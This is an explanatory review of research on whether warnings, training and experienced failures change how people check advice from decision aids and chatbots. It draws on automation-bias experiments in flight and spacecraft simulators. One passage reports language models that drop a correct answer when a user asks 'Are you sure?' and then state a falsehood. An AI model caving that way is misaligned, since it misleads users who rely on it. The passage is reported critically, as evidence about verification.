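# Does training people to verify AI output change how they verify it?

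## What counts as checking, and how researchers measure it

Checking, or verification, means consulting information independent of a decision aid's output, or redoing the work, before accepting the output. A decision aid is any system that gives a person advice which the person may accept or reject, such as a cockpit alarm, a program that flags suspicious moles in photographs, or a chatbot like ChatGPT. All of them are sometimes wrong, and the usual remedy is to ask the user to check. Companies print warnings beside the output. Schools and employers run AI literacy training (instruction in how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them critically). Designers add explanations, links to sources and confidence scores. Psychologists have studied since the 1990s whether such measures change what people do, first with pilots and automated cockpits and now with chatbots.

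For example, a man with a train ticket he can't use might ask a chatbot how long he has to claim a refund. It replies in three clear paragraphs that he has 28 days from the date of travel, must pay a small fee and needs to fill in a form, with a link to the train company's terms. The limit for his kind of ticket is actually 14 days. A line in small grey type above the answer warns that the chatbot can make mistakes. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes such warnings as "ubiquitous" on the major platforms.

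### From knowing to deciding

Suppose the man took a course on AI last month. The course could have changed what he knows about AI's faults, whether he intends to do something about them, how likely he is to check this answer, how likely his check is to expose the error, or what he does with the ticket. Any of these can improve without the next one improving.

He may be able to explain to a friend why language models make things up, but still not plan to check because a refund deadline seems too simple to get wrong. He may plan to check, and would say on a questionnaire that he checks anything involving money, but not do it this evening because he is tired. He may click the link, find "28 days" in a paragraph about season tickets, and leave reassured. Or he may find the right paragraph, see "14 days", and decide that the chatbot probably has the newer rules.

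Researchers measure two of these steps as rates. The verification rate is the share of outputs that a user checks at all. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that a user recognises as wrong, given that the user checked. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, many people who checked medical answers from a language model still failed to spot the errors. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the yes-or-no questions right, the score expected from guessing.

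The final decision can also improve without the earlier steps. If the man distrusts all chatbots, he ignores the answer, files his claim tomorrow and gets his money without checking or detecting anything. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) make a similar separation when reviewing experiments with chatbots and other AI advisors. They distinguish scepticism, verification (attempted or successful) and reliance, and they complain that researchers mostly record reliance and infer the rest. Of the 18 studies in their table, six examine verification and two examine scepticism, while nearly all measure reliance. A study that records only decisions can show that an intervention had an effect, but not whether people checked more, checked better or just grew warier.

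### Accepting and rejecting

An output is right or wrong, and the user accepts it or rejects it:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting correct output. Public concern is mostly about over-reliance. But if people accept fewer wrong answers after a warning or a course, that alone doesn't show that they have become better at checking, because they may also be rejecting more correct ones.

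Counting only the wrong answers a user accepts doesn't show whether she has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For example, a user might accept all 100 of a chatbot's answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. If she responds to a stern warning by rejecting half the answers at random, she will accept 10 wrong answers on average instead of 20. That halves her over-reliance, but she will also reject about 40 right answers and be no better at telling the two apart. A second user who rejects 10 wrong answers and keeps all 80 right ones has learned to identify some of the errors, yet she also accepts 10 wrong answers.

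The second user has discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong, which is distinct from a general readiness to accept or reject output. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, gives each a separate score. To compute either score, a researcher needs to know both how often people accept right output and how often they accept wrong output.

Real data show how misleading one of the two measures can be on its own. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's correct judgment, people kept that judgment 80% of the time, but when the AI contradicted them and was right, they took its advice only 34% of the time. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but mostly they kept their own answers whether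 or not the AI was right. In one of the datasets, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, barely better than chance. Berger and colleagues calculate that people there would have done better by accepting the AI's advice more often. A warning that made them more suspicious would probably have reduced over-reliance but made their decisions worse.

Researchers know this, but they have been slow to change how they measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they tried to measure good and bad reliance separately. Even among these, 13 reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, although some of the others measured the rejection of good advice with different metrics.

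The table also obscures two difficulties. The first is that people can agree with an AI without relying on it, as when a user who already believed the answer was 28 days reads "28 days" in the output. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance cannot be inferred when the person's first answer matches the AI's. Most experimenters therefore have people answer alone, show them the advice, and see who switches; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of this sequence. This method measures reliance more precisely but is less realistic, because hardly anyone writes down their own answer before consulting a chatbot, and doing so may itself make them think harder.

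The other difficulty is that chatbot output is often partly right. The man's answer had the correct form and fee but one wrong number. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu note in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis, that most studies assume an output is wholly right or wholly wrong. A sensible user would keep most of a partly right answer and fix the error, and neither "accepted" nor "rejected" describes that well.

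### What the instruments record

Experimenters can count over-reliance only if they know which outputs are wrong, so most experiments use planted or preselected errors. Villavicencio and colleagues gave each of 192 people eight medical questions with prepared AI answers, four right and four wrong. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, 360 of the 540 responses broke a constraint of the task. These error rates are far higher than most people would accept in a tool they use daily. They probably make participants look more vigilant than they would be with such a tool, because people catch more failures when an aid fails often, as Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report from earlier work on automation in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. Low stakes have the opposite effect, since a paid volunteer who accepts a wrong answer about an illness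 doesn't have that illness.

Logged clicks come closest to recording verification itself. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded when they hovered over a source or opened it. Both rates stayed below 25% for every chatbot. The sample was small, and the two researchers note that cursor movement is an imperfect guide to attention. A more serious problem is that logs can both miss checking and overcount it. A student who already knows why leaves turn red can check the answer from memory and leave no trace. Another might be counted as checking after opening a source, glancing at the logo and closing it.

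Logs also record only what people do inside the software. The medical experiment had a built-in search panel. Participants who saw no confidence display used it for about a third of the questions, but they said that an internet search had informed roughly half of their answers. Some may have exaggerated, and some may have searched in another browser tab, where the experimenters could not see them.

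Review time is easier to record but harder to interpret, because a long pause can mean careful comparison, confusion or a break. The study design can also distort it. In *Is That Clear?*, the questions stayed locked for the first 20 seconds, so someone who skimmed the response in five seconds could get the same review time as someone who needed all 20. The researchers timed the later evaluation page separately, with no minimum.

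Follow-up questions are an attractive measure because AI companies can count them in very large numbers. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) classified 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January. In conversations where Claude produced a document, a program or something similar, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts. Perhaps the polished output made them less careful, or perhaps they ran the program, which is a better test than asking a question but happens outside the chat. Anthropic names both possibilities and adds that people may silently compare an answer with what they already know.

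Asking the chatbot again also does not count as verification here, because the second answer is not independent of the first. Passi and colleagues describe language models that back down when a user asks "Are you sure?" In their example, the model then says the Taj Mahal is in Australia. A user who counts that exchange as a check ends up with less reliable information than before.

Questionnaires collect self-reports, which are people's own accounts of what they did or will do. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said that they always verify a language model's output, 51% that they do so selectively and 11% that they never do. Such figures help show what people think they ought to do, but they are weak evidence of behaviour. Testing a questionnaire in the usual way does not always solve this problem, because the test may also rely on self-report.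 Merritt and colleagues found that people who scored higher on their scale of attitudes to monitoring machines were less complacent (a correlation of −0.42), but they measured complacency by asking the same 475 people how often they would monitor a machine in imaginary situations. They acknowledge that eye tracking would be stronger evidence. Trust ratings are no better as a substitute for observing behaviour. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings do not show whether people rely on the right advice.

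### Automation bias and complacency

Much of the older research takes its terms from aviation. Automation bias is using a decision aid's advice as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information. It leads to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on an aid's wrong advice, as when a crew shuts down a working engine because of a false fire warning. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid gave no alert, as when a crew misses an engine failure because no alarm sounded and nobody looked at the gauges.

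Chatbot answers can lead to both kinds of error. If the man waits three weeks to file his claim, he makes a commission error. If the chatbot didn't mention that he could get a full refund without the fee because the train was cancelled, he makes an omission error. Clicking on the sources for each sentence wouldn't reveal the omission, because no sentence in the reply covers it. Experiments that plant false statements in answers measure only commission errors.

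Complacency is checking an aid less often or less fully than the task requires. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments up to that date, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring the machine. The review found that experts and beginners show both, and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Whether that conclusion holds depends partly on how much checking the task requires. Some researchers have called people complacent only after they missed an error, which Merritt and colleagues criticise as circular. The alternative is to compare how often people check with how often they should, which requires some idea of the right amount.

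### When not checking is reasonable

The right amount is rarely "always". Let *e* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would expose the error, *L* the loss from acting on it, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If 2% of such answers are wrong, the man would catch half of the errors, and his ticket cost £40, then a check is worth 40 pence to him and takes ten minutes of reading the terms and conditions. For a £2,000 holiday the check is worth £20, and he should probably do it. People who are bad at finding errors have less reason to look for them, so teaching people to check well might make them check more often, even if nobody urges them to.

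People seem to reason roughly like this. Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely on AI less when a mistake would do harm, as with an email to the boss, than when it would hardly matter, as with judging the mood of a tweet. Interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted chatbots to give sources, but some admitted that clicking on them felt like too much effort. People use chatbots to save time, and *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) observes that a chatbot does so only if prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the old way of working.

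Accepting a single AI error therefore does not prove bad judgment. Passi and colleagues quote an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and defers to the AI in the one case in 100,000 that it gets wrong, the decision counts as over-reliance in the table above. Fok and Weld would call it appropriate because they judge the strategy rather than the outcome.

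This defence of not checking works only if the user knows *e* for the question at hand. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time overall may do much worse on obscure fare rules. People who don't know *e* rely on signals that are easy to judge. Passi and colleagues report that they often take fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy, but wrong answers can also be fluent, long and fast. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses mathematically how to combine a quick, unreliable check with a slow, reliable one. The best policy uses two thresholds and reserves the slow check for the doubtful cases between them. Its value depends on how well the quick signal predicts whether an answer is right. The loss may also fall on someone other than the person who saves the time, such as a patient or a client, and a calculation that counts only the user's own losses will then be wrong even if its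 numbers are accurate.

A course should therefore not always aim for a higher verification rate. If the man learned to look up every deadline and price instead of capital cities, he might catch more errors without checking more often.

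## The flight simulator: told they may check, must check, or why people fail to check

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a simulated cockpit in which a check took one glance at another part of the same screen. Participants knew that the information there was always right. Checking is rarely that quick or conclusive (the man with the train ticket needs ten minutes to check his answer), so if telling people to check works anywhere, it should work here.

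*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes a screen with four panels. At the top right, a student used a joystick to keep a circle over a moving target, which took the most constant attention. Below that, a small square crossed a map from left to right. Whenever the square touched a red or blue triangle, the student pressed the matching button, as if radioing in a position. The bottom left panel had gauges whose pointers usually stayed in a normal range. When a pointer entered a red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the button for that gauge, or a reset button if three gauges went red together.

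The top left panel held a decision aid called the Automated Monitoring Aid. It displayed messages announcing these events and recommending which button to press. A student could compare any message with the map or the gauges before acting on it.

### Flying with the aid and without it

Eighty students took part in the first study for course credit, half with the aid and half without. Each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in all. The aid gave no message on six of these events, so a student who waited for one would make an omission error. On another six it gave a wrong directive, and a student who obeyed would make a commission error. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways, and that their other instruments were always accurate. Afterwards, all 40 recalled that the instruments were accurate.

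They still missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The aid still helped. On the 88 events where its messages were correct, students with the aid made the right response 83 times on average, and students without it 72 times. (The figure of 0.18 makes the unaided students look slightly better than they were, because on the six critical events any button press counted as noticing, even the wrong one.) Over all 100 events, the aided students scored 88.67 and the unaided 83.68. But a student who obeyed every message and never looked at an instrument would have scored 88, less than one point below the aided students, who had perfectly accurate instruments in front of them.

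Excessive trust in the aid doesn't explain this. The aid was 94% reliable, both in announcing events and in giving correct directives, but the students estimated each figure at about 81%. They thought it was wrong about three times as often as it was, and still followed most of its wrong directives.

Students who gave higher estimates of the share of wrong directives made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Suspicion may have made them look at the gauges, or looking at the gauges may have made them suspicious, since Skitka asked for the estimates after the flights and students who looked would have discovered more of the aid's mistakes. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more commission errors, and this correlation was stronger (0.66).

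### Three instructions, a prompt and a second person

In the second study, everyone had the aid, and the experimenters varied the instructions, the display and the crew size. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Each crew flew four flights, again with six unannounced events and six wrong directives.

A third of the crews were told that they could check the aid's directives against the map and gauges. Another third were told that they must check every directive. The remaining third were told that they must check, and that people fail to because they tend to rely too much on decision aids, which leads to omission and commission errors. They were also told that they could avoid both by watching the instruments without waiting for a message and by verifying each directive. Half the crews in each group also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Two crew sizes, three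 kinds of training and two displays made twelve combinations, with eight crews in each.

Only the training had a significant effect on commission errors:

| What the crew heard before flying | Mean commission errors, out of 6 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| They must check | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Crews told only that they could check did about as badly as the aided students in the first study. Crews ordered to check did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Crews that also learned about automation bias made a third fewer commission errors than those told only that they could check, though they still followed 43% of the wrong directives.

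Skitka reports that these crews did significantly better than both other groups, but the data in her table support only one of those two comparisons. She gives an F of 12.80 for the effect of training. F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and the table's means and standard deviations, with 32 crews per group, give an F of about 3.8. At that value, the gap between 3.84 and 2.59 is still statistically significant, but the gap between 3.31 and 2.59 isn't. So an order to check combined with a lesson on automation bias probably worked better than permission to check, but it is much less certain that the lesson added anything to the order.

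None of the measures significantly reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A plausible reason for the difference is that students know when to check a directive, but not when to look for an event the aid has missed. Students determined to check directives can glance at the gauge each time a message appears and then go back to the joystick. To catch missed events, they have to scan the map and gauges all the time, with no reminder, and their steering gets somewhat worse. The lesson included this instruction, but it is much harder to follow.

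Published accounts differ on which errors the training reduced. A 1998 conference abstract reports that it reduced the students' omission errors, but the NASA report describes a reduction in commission errors. The NASA report is the better authority because it gives the full design and means. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal article on the experiment, also reports a reduction in commission errors.

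The word "Verify" had no significant effect on either kind of error. It appeared beside every directive, right or wrong, so it didn't help students decide which ones to doubt. The grey warning above the chatbot's refund answer has the same weakness. The prompt also could do little about omission errors, because it appeared only when the aid displayed a message.

The second crew member's failure to reduce errors is more surprising. The average miss rate for unannounced events in this study was 31%. If two people each missed events at that rate, and their lapses were independent, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and pairs would miss about 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each size, the study would probably have detected a benefit that large, but pairs and solo students did not differ significantly on either kind of error.

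One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The co-pilots also had less chance to help because, although both students were responsible for monitoring, the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through and only the pilot could press the buttons.

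### How far the training result goes

The drop in commission errors doesn't show that the trained crews checked more. For the second study, Skitka reports only the two kinds of error, not how often crews ignored correct directives. The drop could therefore mean that crews got better at telling wrong directives from correct ones, or that they became more reluctant to follow any directive. The software also didn't record where anyone looked, so both the verification rate and the detection rate are unknown.

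The conditions also favoured the training. Students heard a description of two kinds of error, practised for five minutes, and then flew simulated flights in which the experimenters counted those same errors. They may have remembered the lesson because it was minutes old, or guessed what the experiment was about. The experimenters did not test them again a week or a month later, when an employee who has taken a course is back at work and thinking about other things.

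The low stakes probably worked in the opposite direction, because a wrong button press harmed nobody.

### Whether people looked

A student who obeyed a wrong directive may never have looked at the gauges, or she may have seen that they contradicted the aid and believed the aid anyway. The remedy depends on which happened. A student who didn't look needs a reason or a reminder to look, or a display that puts the gauge in front of her, but looking more often won't help a student who dismisses what she sees.

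Skitka tried to settle the question by giving 200 other students three written scenarios. In one, the student imagines flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a loud bang and smelling smoke. The computer reports that engine 1 is on fire and recommends turning it off, but the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Students chose between the engines 18 times. The stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied, and the nearest airport was either close or far away.

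A score of +1 meant always following the computer and −1 always following the gauges. The average was 0.01. Most students chose whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference. The average was −0.01 in a scenario about a car and 0.04 in one about a nuclear reactor. Skitka concluded that people don't discount gauges in favour of computers once they know what both indicate, and that the students in the simulator had therefore failed to look at the gauges.

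That evidence is reasonable but indirect. The scenarios removed the joystick and the time limit, and students didn't have to look at the gauges because the text told them what the gauges showed. The results show that people can weigh two sources sensibly when both are described explicitly, with percentages. In the simulator, a student might also have glanced at a gauge without taking in what it showed, and the scenarios don't test for that.

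Some commission errors may have come from a preference for acting over waiting, rather than from deference to the aid. In the simulator, the aid's directives always recommended doing something, while the gauges usually called for no action or a different one. In the car scenario, either the computer or the gauges warned of engine trouble while the other showed nothing wrong. When the imagined neighbourhood was safe, students tended to stop the car whichever source gave the warning, even if it was the less reliable one. In the reactor scenario, they leaned towards shutting down, most strongly when failing to do so could release radiation. Pressing a button in the simulator was at least as safe as pulling over on a quiet street, so students may have favoured action there too.

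### Professional pilots

*Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested professional pilots used to computerised cockpits, and they made the same kind of errors as undergraduates with a few minutes of practice. Aviation Today, a trade publication, describes one event from the simulator trials. Before flying from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the pilots were reminded that an engine fire has five other indicators besides the message on the alert display. During the flight, the display showed a message for a fire that didn't exist, and virtually all of them shut down the engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that such a message was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Pilots also tended to remember supporting signs that had never appeared.

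The training that helped the students did not help professional crews. Mosier (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, gave crews display prompts to verify and explicit training about automation bias, and found that neither had an effect. Crews did no better than pilots flying alone. The best predictors of pilots' performance were their performance on a control leg of the flight and the importance of the event.

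Pilots may have had less to learn from the lesson, since their profession already teaches them to compare instruments. Alternatively, the students may have improved because the lesson was new or because they wanted to do what the experimenters wanted, and professionals with settled habits may have been less susceptible to both influences. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. This fits the pilots, but it fits the students only if "prevent" means "eliminate", because they made a third fewer commission errors, which is a substantial reduction.

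In their 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots more accountable than others, but this had no significant effect on performance. When they reanalyzed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, describes a similar pattern in two groups of people. Its finding concerns people who perceived themselves as accountable, although its title suggests that accountability itself reduces the bias.

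The distinction between imposed and felt accountability matters to anyone hoping to improve checking by making someone sign for the result. The experimenters could test the effect of the accountability they imposed, and they found no significant effect. They did not assign felt accountability, so its link with checking may only reflect that careful pilots both take responsibility and check. Pilots might also have reported feeling responsible because they had just checked everything. Neither explanation gives an airline a way to produce that feeling in pilots who lack it.

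A later hiring experiment had a similar result for responsibility and measured checking more directly. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose between job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Some participants were given only general information about the system. Others were also told that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision. Those told about errors scored higher on measures of how intensively they verified the recommendations, but those told about their responsibility did not. People who verified more tended to choose more suitable applicants.

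The hiring study and the simulator experiments made different comparisons, which may explain why a simple warning looks more effective in hiring. Kupfer and colleagues compared people who had heard about errors with people who hadn't. All of Skitka's students knew from the start that the aid could fail, including the group that followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong directives. Her experiments tested what further instruction adds once people already know that the aid makes mistakes, so they couldn't show whether the initial warning made students check more than they would have without it.

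## The space-cabin simulator: being warned of failures or living through them

Skitka could only infer whether her students had looked at the gauges. At the Berlin Institute of Technology, the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and colleagues including Elin Bahner used a simulator that hid each reading until the operator clicked on it, and logged which readings a person opened before accepting a decision aid's advice.

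The simulator, AutoCAMS, represents the life-support system of a spacecraft. Five subsystems automatically keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure and other conditions within a target range until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An aid called AFIRA then raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests what to do. Before ordering the repair, the operator can check the diagnosis by viewing tank levels, flow rates and graphs of the past few minutes. Each click shows one reading for ten seconds. Meanwhile, the operator has to write down a gas level every minute and click on a connection symbol whenever it appears.

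For each diagnosis, the researchers worked out which readings an operator should look at to verify it. The verification score is the share of those readings that the operator opened before ordering the repair, so opening three out of four scores 0.75 and accepting the diagnosis without looking scores zero. The score measures how complete a check was, whereas a verification rate would treat opening one reading the same as opening all four.

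### Two missed alarms in training

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people that a diagnostic aid can fail with having them experience its failures. The experimenters recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one from the analysis for not following the procedure. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. In a second session they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

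Half the students then practised for an hour with an aid that caught all ten faults. For the other half, the aid gave no alarm for two of the ten. These students had to record every fault, and the experimenter gave them feedback on their records every 20 minutes, so that they would know about both misses.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

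| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before faults 1–9, with no alarm showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

The percentages for the first missed alarm are consistent with eight of ten people in one group and two of eleven in the other. With so few people, the size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap that wide would rarely arise by chance.

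The gap had almost closed by the second missed alarm, three faults after the first. Bahner and colleagues attribute this to the warned-only students having now experienced a failure too. The other group didn't improve, as it should have if the second fault had simply been easier to spot. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a similar pattern with modern AI advice. People's performance fell sharply when the researchers made the AI worse partway through, and then partly recovered.

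Everyone heard the warning, as in Skitka's experiments, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown, but experiencing failures evidently added a lot to it. People who work with an aid for long enough will experience failures anyway, but training has the advantage that the first one happens where it can't hurt anybody.

The failure also has to become visible. In the cabin, an unnoticed leak eventually drives a reading far out of range. The man with the train ticket will find out the chatbot was wrong if the company rejects his claim, but someone who gets a wrong date for a battle may never find out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who were told the right answers adjusted their reliance on a language model to match its accuracy within a few rounds. The paper notes that such feedback may be rare in ordinary use, because people mostly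 ask chatbots about things they don't know.

### A lesson about alarms only

Experiencing missed alarms taught students to watch for them, but not to check diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of the students followed it, with almost equal proportions in each group. A sample of 23 could easily be too small to show a moderate difference in errors, but the groups didn't differ in how they checked diagnoses either.

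An earlier companion study, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the opposite result. The aid gave some students false diagnoses during training, and these students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not open more readings while the aid reported no fault. This second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it would be weak evidence alone. The two experiments are more convincing together, because if a failure simply made people more suspicious of the whole aid, both kinds of checking should have increased in both studies.

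The students had reason to learn so narrowly. Those who experienced two missed alarms had also seen the aid correctly diagnose all eight faults it announced, so they had evidence that its alarms were unreliable and some evidence that its diagnoses were good. Bahner and colleagues think it is desirable for people to distinguish between an aid's functions in this way. They also note that an older experiment by Muir and Moray found distrust spreading from one function to another, so lessons may not always stay this narrow.

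Narrow learning makes more work for trainers, though. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function of the aid. AFIRA has two main functions, detecting faults and diagnosing them. A chatbot can invent a source, leave out an exception, misread a contract or get a sum wrong, and nobody has a complete list of its possible failures. If people learn as narrowly from a chatbot's mistakes, someone who has caught it inventing a source may start checking sources and still accept a wrong refund deadline.

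### Opening a reading without taking it in

Students who checked more caught more false diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later rejected the false diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. But about a fifth of the students who followed it had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

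That was only three or four people, but the pattern returned in a larger experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. They gave 42 engineering students one of three versions of the aid, while 14 others worked without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had first opened every reading needed to check it. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without the aid got it right.

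The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid than when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent the same amount of time in both cases.

In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis. They asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Four had opened them all but couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was actually much lower. The remaining student had opened them all and could report the contradiction, but he accepted the diagnosis anyway and gave no clear reason.

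Manzey and colleagues call the second route "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that the students kept up the routine of checking but no longer paid attention to the results. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings. But the questions came after the decision, so some students may have noticed the low nitrogen flow and later misremembered it to fit the diagnosis they had accepted. The airline pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had never appeared may have done something similar. The timing data from the first experiment favour inattention as the explanation, because a student who noticed a contradiction would probably have paused over it.

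These results support half of Skitka's explanation of her students' errors. As she would have predicted, only one of the eleven Berlin students knowingly preferred the aid to the readings. But four others had opened every necessary reading, so a failure to look does not explain their errors.

To increase checking, a hospital or law firm could require staff to open the source behind each AI answer and log whether they did. The four students who opened the readings without taking them in would have scored perfectly on that audit, so a higher verification rate would not have improved their detection rate.

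### What happens as the aid keeps working

Manzey and colleagues expected two opposing processes to determine how much operators check. Each correct diagnosis should raise trust a little and make the next check seem less worthwhile. An operator who skips part of a check without bad consequences is rewarded with saved time, so checking should gradually decline. A failure should have the opposite effect, and a much stronger one.

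The second experiment tested both processes. Half of the 88 students received a false diagnosis at the start. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before a false one at the end. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier account of the same experiment, adds that the experimenters had told all the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them always to cross-check its diagnoses.

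Experiencing a failure had the strong effect the researchers expected. Of the 44 students who had not experienced an earlier failure, nine (20.4%) accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with two (4.5%) of the 44 who had experienced one at the start. The comparison is based on eleven errors, so training by failure may reduce errors by much more or much less than these figures suggest.

The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. The early-failure group's trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and slowly recovered, but their checking stayed at the higher level. A manager who surveyed their trust after an hour or so might have wrongly concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

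The students with an early failure did only five percentage points more checking, which seems too little to explain why they made over three-quarters fewer errors. They didn't take significantly longer over their checks either. They may have read more attentively because they expected that a reading could disagree with the aid. Alternatively, most of the students without an early failure may have checked everything, while a few checked very little, lowering the group's average and making most of its errors.

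The gradual decline was harder to find. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made no more errors than students who had seen five (five errors versus six). In the 2012 paper's first experiment, students opened fewer readings as the aid kept working, but they dropped the ones that were useful but not necessary and still opened about 93% of the necessary ones. They seem to have been learning to check efficiently more than becoming complacent.

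The students were less thorough when a check took more work. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. Those whose aid carried out the repair automatically were the most likely to skip these interventions. The calculation of when checking is worthwhile would predict less checking when a check takes more effort, and checking a chatbot's answer often takes far more effort than four clicks.

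Following the aid blindly would also have worked quite well. A student who accepted all 19 of its diagnoses in the first experiment would have been right about 95% of the time, while students without the aid identified about 91% of their faults correctly.

All of this happened within a few hours. Manzey and colleagues point out that people at work develop such habits over months and years, so the experiments may underestimate how far checking declines.

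### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey wrote with Raja Parasuraman, states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". As in the flight simulator, training in Berlin did not eliminate the bias. Some students who had experienced missed alarms still overlooked the next one, and two who had experienced a false diagnosis accepted another.

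The sentence doesn't justify skipping training, although some people quote it for that purpose. Manzey and colleagues themselves suggest in their 2012 paper that training designers consider exposing operators to failures, and cite the review in support.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), a study of doctors' software, is similarly pessimistic, listing exposure to failures, training about automation bias and prompts to verify among measures that have had little success. It is right about prompts, which helped neither students nor pilots, but too pessimistic about exposure to failures, which had large effects in Berlin on the kind of failure that people had met.

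Fewer accepted errors could still mean that training made people warier without making them better judges. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reports that, in an art task, people who did better when the AI was misleading tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). The Berlin students could settle most cases by checking the readings properly, so they didn't have to choose between trusting and doubting the aid. In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, students with the aid reached about 100% correct diagnoses on the faults it diagnosed correctly, so their checking did not lead them to reject much good advice. Manzey and colleagues don't give the corresponding figure for students who had met an early failure.

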